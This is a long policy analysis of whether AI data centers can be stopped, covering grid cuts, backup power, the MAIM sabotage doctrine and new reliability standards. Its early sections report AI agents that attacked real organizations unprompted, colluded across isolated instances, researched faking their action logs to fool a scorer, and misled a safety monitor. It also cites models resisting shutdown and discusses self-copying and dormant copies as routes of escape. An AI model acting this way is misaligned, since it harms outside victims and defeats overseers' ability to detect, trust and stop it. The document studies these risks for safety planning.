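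None of these incidents ended because someone cut the power or decided to intervene. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found three of them on July 24, during a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of a similar incident. The earliest of the three had happened in April. Anthropic found the Opus 4.6 incident only later, although it had happened in January. By the end of July, the company had reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything. A switch would have made no difference in these cases, because nobody knew there was a reason to use it.

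People did intervene in an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026, this time with internet access deliberately left on. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code.

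The activity began on July 25, but AISI didn't notice it until July 28, when a security alert flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines, without needing to cut the power.

The OpenAI incident was much larger. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and 700 of them took part in a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. The agents also researched how to fake, edit or delete the records of their actions, and built working techniques for faking some of them. They were trying to fool an automated scorer, and METR doesn't describe an attempt to prevent a shutdown. Still, the incident makes the false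 logs in the Brown scenario seem less far-fetched.

Developers have responded with better software. Axios reports that OpenAI now aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with one AI system watching the reasoning of others. Automatic shutdown would avoid waiting for a person, but the monitoring AI can make mistakes. One of Anthropic's existing monitors, tested on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the monitor accepted the model's written reasoning that the internet was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic says its newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, catch this behavior reliably.

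Instructions do not reliably stop a model either. Anthropic's researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with an added reminder to leave outside systems alone. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns after the reminder. Some models have also resisted shutdown in experiments.

The incidents are weak evidence for an outside power switch. When people noticed a problem, they were willing to stop it, and software was enough to do so. None of the cases involved an unwilling operator or an AI system that was trying to stay running, which are the situations that worry Colgan and colleagues. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step toward a catastrophe doesn't automatically support the others. The incidents do show that models will attack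 real systems without being told to, and that people can take days or months to find out.

### If the system has already copied itself

Software is easy to copy, so an AI system that loses power at one site may already be running at another. Colgan and colleagues accept this objection, noting that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device and that pulling the plug is unlikely to work on an agent that can do so before people detect it and order a shutdown. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) points out that waiting for a court order could give an agent enough time to copy itself. Gruetzemacher adds that a system could leave dormant copies on scattered devices and return once people relax their precautions.

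A local power cut therefore works only if people can notice the problem, decide to act and wait out the site's run-on time before the system can establish itself elsewhere. Suppose the system needs two days to do that. If people take three days to notice, as AISI may have done, the system will be gone however quickly the power goes off. If better monitoring lets them notice within an hour and they decide within two more, a direct disconnect stops the system with 45 hours to spare. But if they can only close the gas pipeline and wait for a week's stored fuel to run out, the system has plenty of time to leave.

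Grid independence therefore matters little while detection is slow, but it matters more as detection gets faster. Someone who expects monitoring to improve has more reason to worry about sites that outsiders can't stop quickly.

How long an AI system needs to escape a data center depends on what it has to move. An agent consists of a model, which is a very large file that needs powerful chips to run, and much smaller software that directs the model and stores the agent's passwords. The software can move almost anywhere, but if it still relies on a model running at the original site, shutting down that site disables every copy of the agent. To become independent of the site, the system has to copy the model elsewhere and find enough chips to run it.

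In the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July, Claude never copied itself elsewhere. But in AISI's tests, one agent posted public messages on GitHub, a website for sharing code, with instructions for using accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. Ending the first agent's run would not have removed the messages, and AISI had to work with GitHub to clean them up.

The copying objection is strongest in the case Colgan and colleagues have in mind, an agent small enough to run on rented machines. It is weaker for a system so large that few places in the world could run it, and weaker still for a training run that fills a whole campus. Even if copies of an existing model had escaped, shutting down the campus could keep them from using its chips to train a more capable successor. Sites this large are also the most likely to have their own power plants.

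### If it is running everywhere

Once copies of a rogue AI have spread around the world, authorities would need a response that works everywhere at once. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three options that a country could in principle carry out quickly and alone. The first is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude to create an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics over a wide area. The others are to shut down the global internet and to deploy specialized AI tools against the rogue system.

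None of these is a good option. The pulse would wreck equipment that people need to stay alive. Some of the damage would come through long power lines, which a campus with its own power plant can largely do without, so hospitals might lose power before the AI system did. Shutting down the internet would mean stopping a huge number of separately owned networks, and would cut off the people trying to respond. The third option would require trusting one powerful AI system to defeat another.

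Because there is no good global response to a dangerous system, it is more valuable to stop one while it is still in one place. This strengthens the case for an off switch at each large site, as long as somebody notices the danger in time. It strengthens the case for spending on detection even more, because every other response depends on it.

Stopping a single site also disrupts the services that run on it, and this disruption is growing. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is becoming integral to US critical infrastructure faster than people are learning to manage the risks. If a campus runs the software that dispatches ambulances or balances a regional grid, an official will hesitate to switch it off on uncertain evidence, and the companies and agencies that rely on it will object.

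Gruetzemacher proposes preparing for a shutdown, because officials are more likely to order one if they know that the harm will be manageable. Both camps want standby sites, which would keep essential services running after an enemy attack and would also let officials switch off a suspect campus without stopping ambulances. But the standby sites would have to run a different AI system, or at least one that nobody suspected. Otherwise the suspect system would keep running there after the shutdown.

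### If it can reach the power controls

A power switch is no use if the AI system can override it. An opinion article in RTO Insider, a trade publication on electricity markets, argues that technology companies that put data centers beside nuclear plants should have to pay for strict network separation and show that a catastrophic breach of their AI servers wouldn't force the reactor to shut down. The article is about protecting the reactor, but a network connection could also let an AI system reach the plant's controls and block a command to stop the generators, or start them again.

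On-site generation gives such a system more equipment to target. A gas plant that powers thousands of AI chips must handle sudden swings in their demand, and one way is to let the computers and the power equipment exchange data. Each such link could give the AI system a route to its own power supply.

The 2026 incidents suggest that a model wouldn't always need great skill to use one. In the three cases that Anthropic reported in July, Claude got into real companies' systems by basic methods such as guessing weak passwords and reading credentials from a page left open to the internet. OpenAI's models went further and escaped their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. None of the accounts describes a model reaching a power plant's controls, so the danger is a plausible extrapolation from what models have done.

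This worry is a reason to prefer an outside switch, which an AI system can't reach through the campus network, over an emergency shutdown that relies on the campus's own computers. The switch could still be vulnerable if it had a network connection of its own. The agent in the Brown scenario has already broken into utilities, so it might be able to interfere with the controls that a utility would use to cut it off.

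An AI system can't hack a breaker that a worker opens by hand. A utility can send a worker to a substation to open one, but at a grid-independent site the on-site plant would keep the computers running. The nearest equivalent outside the fence is a manual valve on the gas pipeline, and even after a worker closes it, the computers can run until the site uses up its stored fuel and diesel.

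## The case for leaving AI data centers open to sabotage by rival states

Some strategists think foreign governments, as well as the host country, should be able to shut down an AI data center. If China could disable any American data center that seemed close to producing an overwhelmingly powerful AI, and the United States could do the same to China, neither would gain much by racing to build one.

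Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, made this case in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They predict that powerful states will sabotage AI projects that threaten them, whether or not anyone approves. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and recommend making it as stable as possible by keeping AI projects visible and vulnerable to rivals.

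### From spying to missile strikes

The argument starts from governments' fear that a rival will build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A country that had it alone might invent weapons that overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and a country that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project even if they don't know which outcome to expect.

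Rival states have to notice the project in time. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang single out one warning sign, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves and each generation builds the next. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that under most projections a recursion would take months to years to reach superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act.

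The rival would then start with quiet interference and escalate only if the project continued. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists what China might do to the United States. The mildest step is a cyberattack on training runs and data centers. The next is sabotage that China could deny, such as secretly hiring American criminals to cut fiber-optic cables or damage grid connections. The more severe steps are, in order, assassinating leading researchers, striking data centers and the grid with conventional missiles, launching tactical nuclear strikes, and setting off nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across the country. Each step does some damage and also serves as a warning that worse may follow.

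*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building data centers far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. It also recommends that governments tell each other roughly what would provoke them, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a data center that only runs consumer chatbots. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed making the same case, adds that the US should expand its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

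Despite its name, MAIM works differently from nuclear deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney (2025) objected in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it lacks reliable retaliation and that a victim may not know who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs neither reliable retaliation nor a known attacker, because the saboteur acts before the rival gets its superintelligence, and the prospect of losing a very expensive project can deter a government even if it would never learn who was responsible.

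### What a rival would and wouldn't stop

Foreign sabotage is a poor substitute for an emergency shutdown because a rival's motives may have nothing to do with safety. China would fear a superintelligence that perfectly obeyed the American government at least as much as one that obeyed nobody. But it would have little reason to intervene if a rogue agent running on rented computers were extorting American hospitals. A rival might also leave a dangerous system running because it hoped to steal the model.

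Foreign spies would probably be slow to act as well. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute had full access to the machines and ended their misbehaving test runs within an hour of noticing them. A foreign government would first have to learn of the problem from outside, decide that the evidence was good enough, and accept the risk of retaliation.

So people who worry about loss of control should not count on a rival to rescue them. MAIM helps them only indirectly. If the threat of sabotage makes companies and governments slow down, researchers have more time to make the systems safe before anyone needs to shut one off.

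### What on-site power does to the ladder

Damaging a data center's grid connection is a convenient way for a rival state to send a warning, because it is cheap, need not kill anyone, and leaves damage the company can repair. But a campus that can disconnect from the grid and run on its own power plant would keep computing. The saboteur would have to attack the gas pipeline or the plant's control system instead, and the owner could make those attacks harder too, with stored fuel and better security.

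*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, and a government that felt it had to act would risk nuclear escalation. Delaney similarly suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, because a rival that can hack a data center has less need to bomb it. The White House's AI Action Plan, by contrast, calls for data centers that can withstand attacks by the most capable states.

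On-site power makes covert sabotage harder, but it might make a missile strike somewhat less destructive. An attacker using missiles to stop a grid-fed data center might black out a whole region, including its hospitals. Destroying the gas turbines at a remote campus would probably kill far fewer people, which makes them in some ways a better target than the public grid.

Power cuts also don't delay a training run for long, since it can resume once the electricity returns. Delaney counts sabotage as effective only if it delays American AI by at least six months, and cutting a grid connection would be unlikely to do that alone. It is mainly useful as a warning, so rival states lose one of the easier ways to warn when a campus has its own power plant.

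A bigger danger may be that rivals misread the plant's purpose. Hendrycks and Khoja advise governments not to harden AI projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. They argue that a state that did so while refusing to negotiate and ignoring milder sabotage would give its rivals ample proof of hostile intent. American developers are building gas plants mostly to get running sooner, but the finished campus looks much like one built to survive a war. A Chinese analyst who already suspected an American bid for dominance could easily take the campus as confirmation.

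### Could a rival tell when to act?

MAIM fails if governments can't see how close their rivals are to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the things easiest to count, such as chips and data centers, are unreliable guides. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less money and infrastructure than its US competitors, partly because of better algorithms. A spy agency watching construction sites could miss an advance like that. It could also raise a false alarm, for example if it saw China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and concluded that China was racing to build superintelligence.

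Even a state with perfect intelligence on a rival's AI program might not know when to attack. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by one researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that AI already helps with AI research and will gradually take over more of it. A country could approach full automation in steps so small that none seemed to justify an attack. Inspections would help, but the essay calls the argument for them circular. A state is supposed to get its rivals to accept inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections it can't tell when to carry out the threat.

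Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. Nobody has said exactly how destructive a cyberattack on the US power grid would have to be to bring a military response, and no attacker has yet taken the grid down. This is a fair point about deliberate attacks, which a government knows it is committing, but it applies less well to AI research, where a company might cross the line without intending to or even realizing it.

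### Would sabotage stop a project or only delay it?

*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, a forum post, describes MAIM as an application of the rule that if you blow something up, it stops working. The rule works well for dams and bridges, but AI developers can repair or replace much of what a saboteur damages. They monitor training closely, so they would probably notice tampering and go back to an earlier saved version. Attacks on hardware may reach only some of it. The MIRI essay notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have. The essay's author has also taken part in war games in which the US and China sabotaged each other's AI projects, and has not seen sabotage halt development in any of them.

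Open attacks face equally serious limits. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats a criticism he made with RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller in an earlier response to the MAIM paper, that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If that is right, a threat to stop a project with conventional missiles isn't credible. A state could instead threaten to punish its rival by attacking things unrelated to AI, but according to the MIRI essay, this would be much more likely to escalate out of control.

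*Against racing to AGI* predicts that better algorithms and distributed training will eventually let developers advance AI without giant data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja say that, for now, the largest sites are too big and give off too much heat to put underground easily, and that defending them would take time and money that a country in the AI race needs for research.

Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) argue more broadly that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project. It can slow the project down, make its owner spend money on defense, and steer researchers away from the methods most likely to provoke an attack. This seems right, but it is a much weaker claim than the name MAIM suggests, because the name echoes mutual assured destruction and a malfunction may last only a few months.

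Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would respond with enough sabotage to cause a six-month delay, and if it did, a 60% chance that the US would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. Hardened sites would probably reduce the last two figures, and halving just one of them would lower the total to about 13%.

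### Could the threat start a war?

If each government believes that the other will attack once it feels threatened, each has a reason to attack first and knows that the other does too. AI Frontiers describes this spiral, and Mazarr and his colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The spiral could be worst during another crisis. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Delaney notes that once fighting had begun there, attacks on data centers in the US would seem less outlandish.

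*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to compare the AI race with a nuclear standoff. In the nuclear case, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

V = (I + (1 − p)D) / p

where p is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the cost of striking. Take D as 100 and I as 1. If the strike has a 90% chance of success, the prize has to be worth about 12. If the chance is only 10%, it has to be worth 910. A country that can reliably retaliate is therefore fairly safe if it waits.

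Under the model's assumptions, a country that waits and comes second in the AI race is dominated if the leader controls its superintelligence and ruined along with everyone else if the leader doesn't. So both sides have a strong incentive to move first.

A country could safely wait only if it could reliably sabotage its rival's data centers at the last moment. The better protected those data centers are, the less a government can trust its ability to intervene late, and the more it is tempted to intervene early or join the race.

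Hendrycks and Khoja are partly right that their critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. Sudden breakthroughs and faulty intelligence about rivals would frighten governments under any doctrine, and agreed warning steps could help. But a public threat of sabotage gives rivals a reason to hide and protect their projects, which makes the projects harder to observe and harder to stop without violence.

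### After the Gulf strikes

Delaney listed the lack of precedent as a reason to doubt that China would use missiles against data centers. There is now some precedent. Egypt Independent counts at least five data centers that Iranian or US forces have hit around the Gulf, one of them Iran's own.

The attacks are weak evidence for MAIM, though. Hendrycks and Khoja expected governments to become more accepting of sabotage as they understood the danger of superintelligence, and nothing suggests that Iran had that danger in mind. According to RUSI, Iran wanted to restore deterrence by imposing economic costs on its enemies, embarrassing America's Gulf allies and using up their air defenses. Iran also has no nuclear weapons and struck during a war, so its attacks reveal little about what two nuclear powers would dare to do to each other in peacetime.

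If anything, the strikes have drawn attention to defense. In *Data Center Warfare*, an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Vogt and Kollars (2026) treat giant AI campuses as high-value targets and key terrain to defend. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the US deter attacks on its AI infrastructure by committing to specific responses, such as economic sanctions.

### Hardening as a way to keep the peace

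Mazarr thinks protected data centers would make war less likely. He wants the US and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to make such attacks pointless by hiding, dispersing, hardening and actively defending the infrastructure. He argues that this is closer to what kept the peace in the Cold War, when neither side could gain from striking first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient.

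Resilience doesn't remove a rival's fear of what computers that survive an attack might produce. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses ways to reduce that fear directly, for instance by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI models behave. Delaney doubts that such promises would bind a country once it was powerful enough to ignore other countries.

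The two camps disagree mainly about how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come gradually and unevenly, through many small advances, so that no country faces a moment when it must attack or be dominated. If he is right, hardened data centers would protect against a panicked rival without giving anyone a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. In that case, a site no rival could disable might provoke an attack.

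The gas-powered campuses now under construction don't fit either plan well. They can keep running if their grid connection is cut, which removes one of the milder warnings that MAIM relies on. But they also concentrate a gigawatt or more of computing in one conspicuous place, with the power plant in the open beside it, whereas Mazarr would have the US hide and disperse its AI infrastructure.

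## Whether cutting the grid connection stops a data center

An official who orders a power cut and a saboteur who damages a substation both expect a data center to stop computing when it loses grid power. If it keeps computing, a site that depends on the grid isn't much easier to switch off than one with its own power plant, and moving data centers off the grid weakens emergency shutdown less than safety writers fear. Colgan and colleagues call a grid cut "at best a weak backstop" because data centers have backup power. The best evidence for their view comes from Northern Virginia, where data centers drawing more than a thousand megawatts in total have disconnected from the grid at once at least three times since 2024.

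### The Virginia load losses

At 7:56 on the morning of July 22, 2026, a conductor pulled loose from its metal sleeve on a 230-kilovolt line in Ashburn, Virginia, and caused a short circuit. The apparent cause was badly tightened bolts, which let the joint overheat, according to *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a set of slides from PJM and the local utility, Dominion Energy. The line's protection worked as designed and cleared the fault within two to three cycles of the alternating current, or 33 to 50 milliseconds. For about 80 seconds, the breakers repeatedly reclosed automatically, in case the fault was temporary, and tripped again because it was still there.

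Data centers across the area responded to the disturbance by switching to backup power. The first wave took 2,970 MW off the grid. With so much demand gone, the voltage rose, and about a minute later the high voltage drove off a second wave of 1,099 MW. PJM's total load fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. In Dominion's zone alone, it fell from 17,448 to 13,579 MW, or 22%. (The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, a little more than either of these drops. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW.)

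The power plants were now producing more than customers were using, so the grid's frequency rose from its normal 60 hertz to 60.092. PJM's control room ordered plants to reduce their output and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes; the rules allow 30. The data centers returned to the grid within half an hour. According to PJM, the event had no significant effect on reliability.

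It was the largest such event PJM has experienced. Similar events on July 10, 2024, and February 17, 2025, each involved about 1,500 MW. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes grid reliability standards, investigated the July 2024 event. *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a POWER Magazine commentary by Shalin Savalia, an engineer who works on data center power systems at AWS, summarizes NERC's findings. A failed lightning arrester caused six faults in 82 seconds, and each one cut nearby voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal. Most of the lasting loss, about 1,260 MW, came at the third dip. Many of the data centers had a control scheme that counted voltage disturbances. After three within a minute, it typically moved the site to backup power and kept it there until somebody reconnected it by hand, so the load stayed off the grid for hours.

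None of these events tested a deliberate cutoff. In 2024, the customers' own protection equipment, not the utility's, disconnected all of the lost load, and in 2026 the data centers again disconnected themselves. PJM complains that they disconnect too readily. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, said of the 2026 fault that "they should not disconnect from the grid."

The events are still good evidence of what would happen at first if a utility opened its breaker. A battery system takes over when the voltage disappears, whether because a line broke or because the governor ordered the power cut. Savalia writes that the facility then "keeps computing without dropping a transaction", and the accounts of the July event include no reports of computers going down. So backup equipment can start powering thousands of megawatts of computing within seconds, at many sites at once.

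These incidents are weaker evidence of how long the computing would continue. The 2026 load was back on the grid in half an hour, and the 2024 load in hours. In the longest run described so far, some Loudoun County data centers spent several days on backup power after the 2025 substation fire, but this involved only the sites on one substation.

The events may also be weak evidence about the newest AI campuses. Northern Virginia's data centers carry a large share of the world's internet traffic, and their customers notice any interruption. A campus that trains models can resume from a saved state, so its owner has less reason to pay for backup generators for all its chips. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, for instance, has no uninterruptible power supplies for its AI chips. The value of a grid cut depends heavily on how many AI sites are built this way, and there seems to be no public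 count.

A utility that cuts off a data center can't tell from its meter whether the computers have stopped, because the meter drops to zero either way. In a presentation in NERC's *Emerging Large Loads Technical Conference* (2026), Katelynn Vance of Dominion said it had taken many meetings with customers to understand why their sites had responded so differently to grid faults. Some moved no load to backup, however close they were to the fault. Dominion has put detailed meters at the connection points of 51 data centers, but these also measure only what a site draws from the grid. To confirm a shutdown, someone would have to look for running generators or network traffic, or send a person inside.

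### How long a gigawatt can run without the grid

Suppose a utility cuts power to a campus that draws 1 GW, including cooling. How long the campus keeps computing depends on how much energy it has stored and how much fuel it still receives.

| Supply after the cut | What 1 GW uses | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries | 83 megawatt-hours (MWh) in five minutes | Usually minutes |
| Diesel generators | About 70,000 gallons an hour | About a day on 1.7 million gallons |
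| On-site gas plant with liquefied gas in tanks | About 2.5 million gallons of liquefied gas a day | A week on 17 to 18 million gallons |
| On-site gas plant fed by a pipeline | About 200 million cubic feet a day | As long as the pipeline and the plant keep working |

The battery figure of about 83 MWh is the energy needed to supply 1,000 MW for five minutes. A campus that also uses batteries to smooth out its chips' demand might have far more storage. Four hours at full load would take 4,000 MWh.

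The diesel figure depends on the generators' efficiency. A gallon of diesel contains about 40 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of energy, and a large generator turns 35% to 40% of it into electricity, so each gallon yields 14 to 16 kWh. Generating a gigawatt for an hour (a million kWh) therefore takes 62,000 to 71,000 gallons, or 1.5 to 1.7 million gallons a day.

Even a campus this size can store the usual day or more of diesel, if the owner has bought enough generators to carry the full load, because the fuel is spread over many machines. If each generator produces 3 MW, the campus needs more than 330 of them. Each needs about 5,000 gallons to run for a day, which is less than one road tanker carries.

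Replacing the fuel is much harder than storing it. At 8,000 gallons a truck, the campus would need a delivery every seven minutes, day and night, and the police could stop the deliveries by closing a road. Cutting the grid connection and blocking the trucks would therefore shut down a campus that relies on diesel, but only after a day or so.

A cubic foot of gas holds about 0.3 kWh of heat, so 200 million cubic feet a day implies a plant that is about 40% efficient, which good engines can achieve. A turbine that is 33% efficient would burn closer to 240 million. The difference in efficiency has little effect on how long the campus can run, because the gas supply has no fixed end as long as the pipeline keeps delivering. Without the pipeline, the campus depends on stored fuel, and how much of it an owner should be allowed to keep is for the designers and regulators of these sites to decide.

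These figures are for a campus running at full load, but it could run at less. If the operator switched off nine tenths of the computers, a one-day supply of diesel would last somewhat less than ten days, because generators are less efficient at low load and some equipment has to stay on. The remaining computers would be no use for a large training run, but running a trained model takes much less hardware. An AI system that controlled the site's computers, or an operator who refused to stop, could therefore make the fuel last much longer by shutting down less important work.

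How long the diesel lasts can decide whether cutting the grid connection stops an AI system in time. In the earlier example, the system needs two days to establish itself elsewhere. If people take an hour to notice and two more to decide to cut the connection, a campus with a day of diesel loses power after about 27 hours, 21 hours before the system's two days are up. If the campus halves its load, the diesel lasts about two days, and the power fails about three hours too late.

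Dependence on the grid therefore makes a campus easier to shut down, but by less than the term "grid-independent" suggests. Cutting the grid connection reliably stops the computers within minutes only if the campus has no backup power. Grid dependence helps a lot when the shutdown can take a day, because a campus without its own power plant can't outlast a siege.

### What a sudden cut does to everyone else

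The Virginia events also show that a mass shutdown could destabilize the grid. If losing a large block of demand pushes the frequency or voltage too high, equipment elsewhere disconnects to prevent damage. ERCOT's *New Ride-through Requirements for Large Computational Facilities* (2026), a fact sheet from the operator of the Texas grid, warns that a routine disturbance can grow in this way until it damages equipment and cuts off other customers.

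Texas is more vulnerable to this than Virginia because it has its own grid, while Virginia's grid operator, PJM, belongs to a network that spans most of the eastern United States. In an opinion piece for Utility Dive, Owens recounts eight events between 2020 and 2023 in which an industrial site on the Texas coast dropped 400 to 700 MW of load. The frequency rose as high as about 60.11 hertz, above the peak in Virginia in 2026, even though more than five times as much load disappeared in Virginia. Ireland's grid is smaller still, and its losses of data center load have grown from 74 MW in January 2022 to 387 MW in May 2025.

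ERCOT has estimated how much load Texas can lose at once. According to ERCOT's *FAQ* (2025), the original analysis used the most limiting conditions found in its past records, which occurred at 2:47 a.m. on March 12, 2024. The plants running then had unusually little room to reduce their output. ERCOT also assumed that the lost load would stay off. A September slide deck from ERCOT (2025) used a limit of 2,600 MW. By June 2026, the limit was 3,200 MW, according to Huang's *PGRR 122 Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load* (2026).

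Suppose officials wanted to stop 10 GW of data centers in Texas, perhaps because copies of one dangerous system were running at many sites. That is nearly a quarter of the 41.8 GW of active US data center load reported in *NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026). If they cut no more than 2,600 MW at a time, they would need four steps. They would still need four under the newer limit of 3,200 MW, because three steps would leave 400 MW connected.

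Between steps, the operator would have to turn down power plants until supply matched demand again. If each pause took nine minutes, as in Virginia, the fourth cut would come about half an hour after the first. The pauses could be longer on a night like the one in the study, when many plants were already near the lowest output they could sustain.

The limit applies to unexpected losses of demand, though, and a planned shutdown needn't be unexpected. With some warning, ERCOT could reduce power plants' output in advance and perhaps take bigger steps. It could also ask the data centers to reduce their demand gradually, but if their operators were willing to cooperate, officials would hardly need to cut the power. Losing a single 1 GW campus is well within the Texas limit, so the danger to the grid is a reason for caution only when officials want to stop several large sites at once.

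Texas is trying to ensure that no single failure disconnects more than 1,000 MW. Huang's slides describe a planning rule that sets this limit for sites whose owners applied for a connection study from June 2025 onward. The rule protects the grid, but it also means that a new 2,000 MW campus will need connections that can't all fail together, so anyone who wants to cut it off from the grid will have to do so in more than one place.

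Cutting grid power to data centers with backup would remove their full load from the grid while the computers kept running. A saboteur could cause the same result with much less effort. Cheng (2026), in *Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads*, found four groups of large loads in Texas that could each drop between 5,400 and 6,000 MW after one fault if they were running at their full approved capacity. None yet runs above 3,200 MW, and ERCOT warned their owners in *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026) that it may restrict them if they do. Without such restrictions, an attack on one power line, intended to shut down data centers, could black out homes and hospitals while the data centers kept running on diesel.

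A grid-independent campus has a safety advantage here. While it is islanded, it draws no power from the public grid, so its staff can open every breaker at once without disrupting the neighbors' supply. The campus's own generators lose their load and trip. If all 10 GW in the Texas example were islanded, the sites could stop together in seconds, provided that each had a working direct disconnect and someone willing to use it.

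The advantage depends on how the campus is connected when it shuts down. A campus that can island but is drawing 500 MW from the grid will remove 500 MW of demand when it stops. A campus that sells its surplus could do more harm, because if the computers stop and the power plant doesn't, up to a gigawatt of unwanted power might flow onto the grid. The safe order is to disconnect from the grid before stopping the computers. The plant would have to be set up to do this automatically for the whole sequence to take seconds.

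Grid dependence thus gives outsiders some power to stop a data center, but makes it risky to stop many quickly. People who want sites to stay on the grid for safety are mostly thinking of one rogue campus, and cutting off one campus carries little risk. The risk would be a serious obstacle in the emergency they fear most, when a system has spread to many sites and must be stopped quickly.

### What the new reliability standards require

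On July 16, 2026, six days before the July event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to write the first reliability standards for data centers and other large computing sites. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) gives NERC until December 31, 2026, to file them and until March 1, 2027, to file a plan for further standards. NERC already planned to file by the end of the year, but the commission wanted more certainty than a voluntary timetable could provide.

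The work is on schedule. The standards passed NERC's final ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*), and NERC sent its proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). Brinckman expects approval in early 2027. The standards would apply to computing sites of at least 50 megawatts that connect to the grid at 100 kilovolts or more.

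Regulators are now requiring data centers to stay connected through brief disturbances, which engineers call riding through, and to obey instructions from the grid operator. Both duties are easy to confuse with an off switch.

Riding through would have prevented most of the Virginia losses. NERC has left a ride-through requirement for the second round of standards, expected in 2027, but Texas has had its own rule since August 1, 2026. Under the version that ERCOT presented to the NERC conference in February, a site could draw less power while the voltage was low but had to return to 90% of its earlier consumption within two seconds of the voltage recovering. ERCOT also proposed to ban schemes that disconnect a site solely because a certain number of dips have occurred. Neither requirement is retroactive, and Huang notes that most existing sites and most of those due to open soon are exempt.

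A site could comply with every ride-through rule and still run for days after a utility deliberately cut its grid connection. At the same conference, Schneider Electric, which makes uninterruptible power supplies, described new software that keeps its equipment ready to return to the grid during a short, deep dip. The batteries carry the load for up to 1.5 seconds. If the grid is still down after that, the equipment switches fully to battery power, as it always has. A utility that opened its breaker to stop an AI system would leave it open for far longer than 1.5 seconds, so the batteries and then the generators would take over.

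The duty to obey instructions looks more promising. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) summarizes the August drafts, which would require the owner of a computing site to comply with operating instructions from the organizations that run the grid. The site's operators would also have to be able to speak to the grid's control room and train for spoken instructions. A grid operator that wanted a campus to stop drawing power would know whom to call, and the campus would be legally required to comply.

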